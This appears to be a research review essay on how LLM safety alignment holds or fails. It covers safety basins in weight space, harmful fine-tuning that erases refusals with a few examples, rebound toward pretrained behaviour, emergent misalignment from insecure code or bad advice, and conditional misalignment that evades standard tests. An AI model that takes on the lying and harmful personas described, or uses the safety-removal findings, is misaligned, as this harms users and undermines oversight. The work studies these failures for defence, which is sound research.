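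In all four models, small random changes to the weights left the attack success rate as low as before, but past a certain size of change it jumped almost at once to a high level. Peng and colleagues named the range where the rate stayed low the "safety basin". Test scores in maths, history and policy instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually around them. Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently when the attack success rate was high, which suggests that they hadn't stopped refusing merely because they were producing gibberish.

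They summarized each model's region in a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[\,100 - S(\alpha)\,\big], \qquad S(\alpha) < 100$$

VISAGE is the average safety margin over changes of up to half the size of the weights, which Peng and colleagues averaged again over three random directions. The condition on the right leaves out points where the model refuses nothing. If the definition is read literally, a model that refused everything out to $\alpha = 0.1$ and nothing beyond would score 100, the same as one that refused everything out to 0.4. Peng and colleagues accordingly describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work, although later papers often treat VISAGE as a measure of the region's size.

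Llama 2 had a VISAGE score of 85.3. Vicuna's was 73.3 in one of the paper's tables and 77.4 in another. Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on ten harmful examples. On the full list of 520 AdvBench prompts, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 85.2% for Llama 2 and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna. Llama 2, with the higher VISAGE score, held up slightly better, as they had hoped, but the comparison covers only two models, and both lost nearly all their safety.

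The safe region also depends on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that chat models usually receive before the user's message. When Peng and colleagues removed it from an early version of Mistral, the VISAGE score fell from 74.1 to 20.8, even though the weights hadn't changed. A statement about a model's safe region therefore has to specify the prompt, just as a statement about which basin a worm cell is in has to specify which signals are present.

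### Random directions and chosen ones

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found similar flat regions for general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Pretraining creates a broad region for basic language ability, and later training adds regions for particular skills, some smaller. In the Llama and Qwen models tested, the safety region was as large as the basic one, but in Mistral it was much smaller. The regions widened during pretraining and were wider in larger models. A Qwen model with half a billion weights had no clear flat region.

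Some of the sharpness comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues instead used the probabilities the model assigned to answers, the landscape became smooth. They still think the flat region is more than an effect of scoring, because the altered models inside it often worded their answers differently and still got them right.

They also compared random changes to the weights with changes from training, rescaling them all to the same length. The table shows how these changes affected safety, mostly in a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights.

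| Direction of change | Effect on safety as the weights move |
|---|---|
| Random | None until the edge, then collapse |
| Towards Qwen's own further-trained version | Much the same as random |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Narrower region with a sharper edge |
| Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers | Rapid collapse, with other abilities intact |
| The most damaging direction an algorithm could find | Collapse at the smallest change tested |

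The random test is a form of basin stability, though the weights don't have to return to their original values. Chen and colleagues found with 99% confidence that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight left Qwen's safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions. Testing 44 random directions is enough to support such a claim if all of them pass. But the remaining directions include disastrous ones, as the last row of the table shows, so the boundary can still be very close.

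Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee that connects the two measures. Suppose that copies of a model with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every weight get an average safety score of $p$. If any fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$, the noisy copies of the new model will score at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

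where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the Qwen model they have $p \ge 0.9$ at $\sigma = 0.003$. The guaranteed score therefore falls to 50% once the weights have moved by about 0.0038. Random noise of that strength, spread over 7 billion weights, moves them by about 250, some 65,000 times as far. The real boundary may be well beyond 0.0038, but random tests alone can't guarantee it.

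*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) gives a local formula for the worst case. Let $L$ be a loss that measures unsafe behaviour, $\tau$ the highest acceptable loss, and $\lambda_{\max}$ the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Near a minimum, any change smaller than

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2(\tau - L)}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

keeps the model acceptable. If one direction among billions becomes a hundred times as steep as all the others, the safe distance falls to a tenth. An average over random directions would hardly register it.

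### Is there a safe direction?

Developers could avoid the dangerous directions if they knew which ones they were. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the "alignment direction" as the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of the base model it came from, before safety training. They found that a model stays safe after large changes along this direction but quickly becomes unsafe when changed along the directions that harmful fine-tuning takes. They call the safe region a "narrow safety basin", which is long in the alignment direction and thin in the harmful ones.

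Harmful fine-tuning turned out to be almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction. That is weak evidence by itself, since nearly any two directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular. The better evidence comes from the method they built on it. They split each update into a part along the alignment direction and a remainder $\Delta W_\perp$, then penalized the remainder:

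$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W_\perp \rVert^2$$

Llama 2 was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 0% to 20% were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of malicious requests on average. With the penalty, it did so for 4.1%, with about the same accuracy on the intended task.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea behind this. They identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Compared with keeping an equally large part along random directions, this improved maths scores more after maths training, but it also made the models more harmful after training on harmful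 answers. The differences were often small. In a Llama model with a billion weights, keeping three quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.55 for random directions.

They also tried removing the alignment directions from updates trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. They conclude that a model is easy to change in these directions, whether the change is helpful or harmful. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because moving along the exact line from the base model to the aligned one is a narrower test than moving anywhere among the main directions of that change. But if Ponkshe and colleagues are right, Yang and colleagues' penalty may work mainly by limiting how much the model changes, and staying near the alignment direction wouldn't ensure safety.

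### Choosing data that move the model less

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues use the safe region to investigate which fine-tuning examples damage a model's safety. They measured the size of the gradient for each example in Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. This size reflects how strongly training on the example would change the model's weights. They then fine-tuned copies of a model on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with middling ones, or 3,000 chosen at random.

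| Model and examples used | VISAGE | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 2.1 |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4 |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7 |
| Middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 67.7 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 48.9 | 15.1 |
| Random | 52.8 | 9.8 |
| Middling gradients | 59.3 | 4.9 |

Many of the large-gradient examples ask for a very short answer, such as a category label, where the aligned model would normally write several sentences. Their content is harmless, but they conflict strongly with how the model has learned to respond. Training on examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better than training on those with mid-sized gradients, but the model scored one or two points lower on the tasks it was meant to learn.

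These VISAGE scores can't be compared with those from other papers, because Bach and colleagues adjusted the range of weight changes to suit each model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, reports 56.1 as the best result for repairing the same Qwen model after fine-tuning. Within the table, though, every row after fine-tuning is worse than the row before it. Choosing better data slowed the drift, but nothing in the table reversed it.

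### Staying safe is not the same as returning

The word "basin" is misleading here. In the one-gene switch, a cell pushed from 2 down to 1.5 returns to 2. If someone shifts a model's weights slightly, the model is still safe, but its weights don't move back. Peng and colleagues tested whether a shifted model still behaves well, and nothing changed its weights between the shift and the test. The safe region they found is more like a table top than a valley. It would be a basin of attraction only if further training brought the weights, or at least the behaviour, back.

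The difference shows up when there is more than one push. Suppose the edge is at a distance of 0.4 and each round of fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1. If every round goes in the same direction, the model reaches the edge after four rounds. If the rounds go in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to one another, the distance after $k$ rounds is about $0.1\sqrt{k}$, and the model reaches the edge after 16. If something halved the displacement between rounds, as in the toy calculation for corrigible agents, the distance just after each round would level off at 0.2 for pushes in the same direction and about 0.12 for pushes in random directions, and the model would never reach the edge.

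Developers can add a pull of this kind with a penalty or with safety examples. Yang and colleagues' penalty grows as the weights move away, which pulls them back. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, the attack success rate stayed below 2%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) repaired models with 50 safety examples after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones had disrupted their safety. But the pull lasts only while whoever trains the model keeps applying it, and someone who wants an unsafe model will leave it out.

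So we need to know where training leads when nobody adds a pull towards safety.

### Elasticity: a pull towards pretrained behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an aligned model tends to return towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

Their theoretical argument is about the amount of data. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into fewer bits, so they measure how well a model has learned a dataset by how well it compresses it. Suppose a model has learned a huge pretraining dataset and a much smaller alignment dataset, and then someone adds a little new data. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the model's fit to each old dataset changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

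$$\frac{\text{change in fit to alignment data}}{\text{change in fit to pretraining data}} \;\sim\; \frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}$$

They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further, so if there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the alignment behaviour should weaken roughly 10,000 times as fast as the pretraining behaviour.

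The proof assumes the model learned all three datasets together. In real training, the model learns them in order, with the alignment data coming later, and that order should affect the result. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular statistical distribution for the data and say that this assumption needs checking. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the experiments.

Ji and colleagues tested whether a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

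Another experiment tested for a rebound by fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on more of the good examples scored higher at first, then fell faster and ended lower. Scores fell steeply at first, then more slowly as the models neared their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, in a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It was also steeper in versions of a small Llama model that had seen more pretraining data.

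This result is compatible with the finding that larger models have wider safe regions. Those regions are wide under random changes to the weights, whereas Ji and colleagues trained their models on exactly the opposite of what they had just learned. A larger model can tolerate more random change and still learn faster from examples, including bad ones.

The rebound alone doesn't show elasticity, because training on unsafe answers would make a model less safe with or without it. The shape of the decline does point to elasticity, especially the finding that more safety training led to a faster loss of safety.

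### What the rebound depends on

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive an equation for the rebound. In a simplified form, for a model choosing a single next word, it is

$$\Delta S \;\propto\; S(1-S)\,(q^+ - q^-)\cdot(p - \pi)$$

Here $S$ is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the probabilities of each possible next word in its aligned and misaligned answers. The word probabilities are $p$ in the training data and $\pi$ in the current model. The part with $p$ is called the driving force, since it comes from the data, and the part with $-\pi$ is called the rebound force, since it comes from the model's current probabilities.

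The rebound force can't move a model unless the model trains on data that differ from its own answers. If the data match those answers exactly, $p$ equals $\pi$ and the model doesn't change.

The equation also predicts that narrow training is easier to undo. For a model that nearly always refuses, the rebound force is roughly the sum of the squares of the probabilities in $q^+$. That sum is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word, and 0.1 if refusals start with ten different words equally often. Huang, Chen and Dong tested this with four sets of safety examples, ranging from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster from the same starting level. This happened even when the later training used Alpaca's ordinary instructions, which aren't meant to undo safety, so it is the best evidence here that models can be pulled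 away from alignment without anyone intending it.

The same pull acts on misaligned models. When Huang, Chen and Dong first trained models to be misaligned and then trained them on harmless answers, the bad behaviour disappeared after only a few steps. Aligned and misaligned models both quickly returned to where they had started, however long the original fine-tuning had lasted.

As with Chang and colleagues' blood cells, one measurement returned to its starting level but the rest of the state did not. The researchers took models that they had made safe and then unsafe again, chose the copies whose safety scores matched the starting level, and gave them safety training again. Models relearned faster if their original safety training had been longer. The same was true of misaligned models, so a model that harmless training appears to have fixed can become misaligned again after very little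 bad data.

These experiments used base models of 2 to 8 billion weights and short fine-tuning runs, and the theory assumes the same conditions. Developers' full safety training uses far more data and other methods, and may be harder to undo.

### Moving the place that models return to

If models slip back towards their pretrained behaviour, developers could try to improve that behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models that differed only in their training data about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For two of the models, the data included extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

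The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They had based the synthetic documents on one set of scenarios, drawn from articles, and held back another set, drawn from textbooks.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
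| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It also worked on the textbook scenarios, so the models had not just memorized the right answers to the article set.

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining was nearly as effective as including them throughout, with misaligned rates after fine-tuning of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively.

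The advantage survived, but that isn't evidence of an attractor. In several settings, the models that began well became slightly worse during fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest this happened because the fine-tuning data dealt with other dangers, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous information. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary web text, which is hard to explain if models return to what they first learned. Starting well also didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

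### Does it carry over to realistic work?

Two-option questions are very different from the tasks that AI agents do. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Midtraining is a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. None had any safety training.

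On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about aligned AI and the copy that had read about misaligned AI did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. Perhaps any reading about alignment makes a model more alert to the subject. The three copies did not clearly differ on tests where the model acted as an agent. The reasoning training affected realistic behaviour more than the documents did. OpenAI calls these results early and notes that other documents, or more of them, might work better.

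In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what later training can undo. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crews. They trained one copy of a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about clerks who save money. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice.

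When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other model saved money 92% of the time. So the documents determined how the models interpreted ambiguous examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, 2% of the total, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the other model saved money 46% of the time.

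This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Ji and colleagues' argument, because the documents contained thousands of times as many tokens as the 164 examples. The examples had the advantages of showing the exact task and coming last. The amount of data clearly isn't all that determines which behaviour the model ends up with.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses, and in a separate run Baines and colleagues showed the model examples of only five. The documents about the charter raised the model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights.

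These results come mostly from one artificial task and one run per condition, and the developers of the leading models may have better methods. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which documents about the company's principles for its models improved the models' behaviour on unfamiliar agent tasks, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning.

Their least reassuring finding is that the loss was hard to detect by questioning the models. They compared the charter model that followed the charter 90% of the time with the one that followed it 13% of the time. The two answered questions about its clauses about equally well, and they stated a preference for following rules over making a profit at about the same rate.

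## Why training on narrow bad advice produces broadly misaligned models

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

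Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In a control experiment, the user's messages asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, and training on the same code caused almost no broad misalignment.

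A model trained on bad advice about one subject can fit the examples either by becoming bad at that subject alone or by becoming bad in general. The examples are compatible with both, so emergent misalignment tests which set of values training falls into when the data don't settle it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that experts in a survey failed to predict which of the two would happen.

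### The narrow solution and the general one

In that paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced both kinds of model and compared them. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on about 6,000 health questions with subtly harmful answers. Ordinary training made it broadly misaligned. They also tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad. A smaller share of bad examples prevented this, but then the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

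They succeeded by penalizing change elsewhere:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda D$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's word probabilities differ from the original model's on subjects other than medicine. $\lambda$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

| Training data and method | Bad answers to medical questions (%) | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) |
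|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | about 60 | about 40 |
| One part bad medical advice to twelve parts good advice on other subjects | under 5 | 0 |
| Bad medical advice, with the penalty | up to 65 | 0 |

So a model can learn the narrow solution, but the penalty has to be strong. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the change that training had made.

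Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three forms. One was a list of 5,120 numbers added to the model's internal activity at its middle layer, and the other two were small sets of extra weights at the same layer. The rest of the model stayed fixed.

*Efficiency* is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change. If $\Delta$ is the change that training made to the original weights $\theta$, one can stretch or shrink it to any size $r$ and measure

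$$\ell(r) = \mathcal L_{\text{medical}}\!\left(\theta + r\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

The narrow solution typically needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, and even there its loss was higher than the general solution's.

*Stability* is how little the training loss rises when noise disturbs the change. The researchers replaced the learned numbers $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y$$

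where $y$ is noise perpendicular to $x$. If $y$ is as long as $x$, this turns $x$ without changing its length, by about 6 degrees at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 30 degrees at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. At every noise level and in all three forms, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

Surprisingly, a model that is bad at everything fits bad medical advice better than one that specializes in it. One possible reason is that the specialist must first recognize each question as medical, and confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. The loss on a word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the general model always gives the harmful word a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The specialist gives it 0.7 in 95% of cases, but only 0.01 in the 5% where it mistakes the question for a non-medical one. Its average loss is 0.57, which is worse than the general model's even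 though it does better on nearly every example. But language models are good at recognizing medical questions, and a specialist could treat doubtful cases as medical, so this may not be the reason.

### Taking the penalty away

Soligo and colleagues then started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. Both the list of numbers and the extra weights moved to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned.

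This is the closest any experiment on emergent misalignment comes to Chang and colleagues' test, in which displaced blood cells drifted back. Some movement was to be expected, because the penalty had been holding the model where its medical loss could still fall. Where the model ended up is more informative, because if the narrow solution had its own basin, the model should have settled nearby and stayed narrow.

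Conversely, when the researchers added the penalty to a model that was already broadly misaligned, it eventually reached the narrow solution. So the penalty seems to change where the attractor is, as the signals in the worm's vulva do. There is no sign of two attractors side by side with a boundary between them.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for another solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell as they trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice. No run behaved clearly better than another while reaching a similar or lower training loss. They acknowledge that the search was limited, because all the runs may have reached the same solution.

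The general solution is a stereotyped kind of evil, but it has many of the properties that alignment researchers would like good values to have. Training finds it without anyone aiming for it, returns to it from a nearby state, and leaves it fairly resistant to noise. Efficiency and stability don't measure whether values are good, because both are defined by the loss on the training data, which here consists of harmful advice. Showing that a set of values is easy to reach and hard to disturb therefore doesn't show that those values are good.

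### When training stays narrow

Soligo and colleagues found emergent misalignment in every model they tested, with sizes from half a billion to 32 billion weights. They note that their two measures have little theory behind them and that nobody has yet used them to predict how a model will generalize.

Training doesn't always favor the general solution. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. When they trained only a small set of added weights, 3.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. However, training all the weights on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in more than 20% of answers.

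One explanation is that becoming bad in general is a shortcut. On this account, a small change to the model can't capture the details of insecure code, so it relies on something the model already has, while a larger change can fit the code directly. If so, the general solution may have seemed more efficient and stable partly because the comparison used small changes.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models. The models mastered the task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. They apparently passed through something like the narrow solution and left it when training continued.

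Comparisons between these misalignment rates need care. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge, usually another AI model, scores the same answers.

### Characters from pretraining

The leading explanation for why models learn the general solution is that pretraining has already supplied it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model has to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to.

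On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. A programmer who hides security flaws in code is more likely to be malicious than one who doesn't, and malicious people also behave badly in other ways. Supplying the flaws isn't a sign of malice if the user asked for them, which would explain the result of Betley and colleagues' control experiment.

The rule for updating the odds between two characters $A$ and $B$ makes the argument more exact:

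$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{examples})}{P(B \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{examples} \mid A)}{P(\text{examples} \mid B)}$$

Suppose a malicious character starts out a million times less likely than a helpful one, but is ten times as likely to give each bad answer. After six examples the two are equally likely, and after twelve the malicious one is a million times more likely. A character who is malicious only about medicine is just as likely to give bad medical advice as one who is malicious about everything, so examples of such advice don't change the odds between those two. If pretraining text contains many characters who are malicious about everything and few who are malicious only about medicine, the broadly malicious character remains more likely.

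Training evidently doesn't follow this account exactly. If it did, a small amount of good advice on other subjects should be enough to rule out a character who is bad in every domain. In Soligo and colleagues' mixtures, good advice had this effect only when it greatly outnumbered the bad advice.

OpenAI researchers found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components called features, on pretraining text. They then looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. The most influential one responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made that model misaligned, and subtracting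 it from misaligned models' activity suppressed their bad behaviour.

Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a Qwen model the same answers twice, with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless the first time and careful the second. The differences in the model's activity defined a few directions, which were largely the same across four unrelated topics. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions had no effect. But blocking the directions Nadaf had found also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment did not separate the general solution from the narrow one.

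The effect of such a block may depend on the data. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a Qwen model away from a misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation with similar effects in four open models. Fine-tuning on human-written documents linked to these features did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI generated from the same content did. This suggests that misalignment depends on the form of the training examples as well as on the presence of an unpleasant character in them.

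### A villain, or just nearby questions?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the model becomes a different character. They think it generalizes from its training examples to similar questions, as models usually do.

To test this, they took 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each lay from the average training question in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, questions nearer the average received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Distance predicted almost none of the harmfulness in the original models' answers. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice also roughly halved the misalignment.

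Li, Dai and colleagues also challenge a finding that had supported the persona account. Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different bad datasets develop nearly the same misalignment direction. In a model called Olmo, Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed that the directions produced by bad medical and financial advice were very similar, with a score of 0.77 where 1 means identical. The directions produced by medical advice and insecure code scored only −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

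This is good evidence against a single evil character that behaves equally badly everywhere, but weaker evidence against selection among characters, because a model might learn a character that appears only in certain contexts. Since the distance measure comes from the original model, this account also implies that pretraining has a large influence on how far bad behaviour spreads.

Their comparison with deliberate role-play is less convincing than its average suggests. When they instructed four original models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, but individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The lowest closely matched that model's result after harmful fine-tuning.

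### Damage to the whole cast

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, dispute a different part of the account, the assumption that fine-tuning changes only which character the model plays and leaves its set of characters intact. They propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

In one study, models from four families answered a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 characters, ten times for each item. GPT-4o originally chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers. That share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Its answers in the same role also varied more between repetitions. Across the four families, a measure of this consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training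 on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself.

A comparison with the original models playing toxic characters supports their view better. In those roles, the original models gave care and fairness low ratings, while the models trained on insecure code mostly rated both highly. Adopting a toxic character wouldn't explain these high ratings.

Costa and Vicente accept that a shift towards a darker character and a collapse can happen together. If collapse is a large part of the effect, the general solution may be more like a loss of the structure that kept good values in place than a coherent set of bad values. The evidence from model internals is still slight. In one Qwen model, the differences between characters occupied fewer directions after training on insecure code, but this reduction exceeded the secure-code model's by only about 7 percentage points in the last layer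 and half a point averaged over all layers.

### How easily good behaviour comes back

Training on narrow good examples might reverse the broad misalignment that narrow bad ones cause. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although the insecure code had nothing to do with health. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

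Such quick recoveries can be misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the retrained model could become misaligned again.

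The effect of retraining may also depend on what it teaches. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training models to recognize their own writing reduced the misalignment caused by each of three bad datasets, all of which had weakened that ability. Training a second ability helped with two of the datasets but not with bad medical advice, which had improved the second ability instead of weakening it.

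Misalignment can also persist without showing up on standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When it was instructed to format its answers like code, 0.41% were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

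Mixing the good and bad data left much more misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual test, but adding the coding instruction raised the figure to 22.3%. Dubiński and colleagues interpret this as a conditional persona, which appears only when the prompt resembles the training data.

Retraining may not simply reverse the earlier training either. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put a Llama model through five rounds of misalignment and realignment, in one case using the same dataset with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The model was somewhat less unsafe after each harmful round than after the previous harmful round, and somewhat more unsafe after each corrective round than after the previous corrective round, until its scores settled between the two extremes.

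## Models that retrain or rewrite themselves: do their values hold?

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, people chose the data that changed a model, but Christiano's claim that corrigible AI systems would build better-aligned successors is about systems that change themselves. Two studies from 2026 come closer to self-modification, with models writing the training data for their successors in one and their own instructions in the other. An earlier study only asked models which changes they would accept.

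### Training on the previous model's answers

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted a trait in a model and then trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. They used seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, which they planted with risky financial advice.

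Each run began with a model fine-tuned on a small set of examples that displayed the trait. That model then responded to ordinary prompts, such as requests for advice about work or health, and the next model trained on its responses. The prompts were not designed to bring up the trait, so it persisted only if it affected what the model wrote about other things.

They ran this loop with three training methods:

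- In *supervised fine-tuning*, the next model learns to imitate the previous model's answers. Each cycle normally starts from a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text carries the trait forward.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* uses the same loop, but the models write free-form documents instead of answers. It is a very small imitation of pretraining on a web full of AI-written text.
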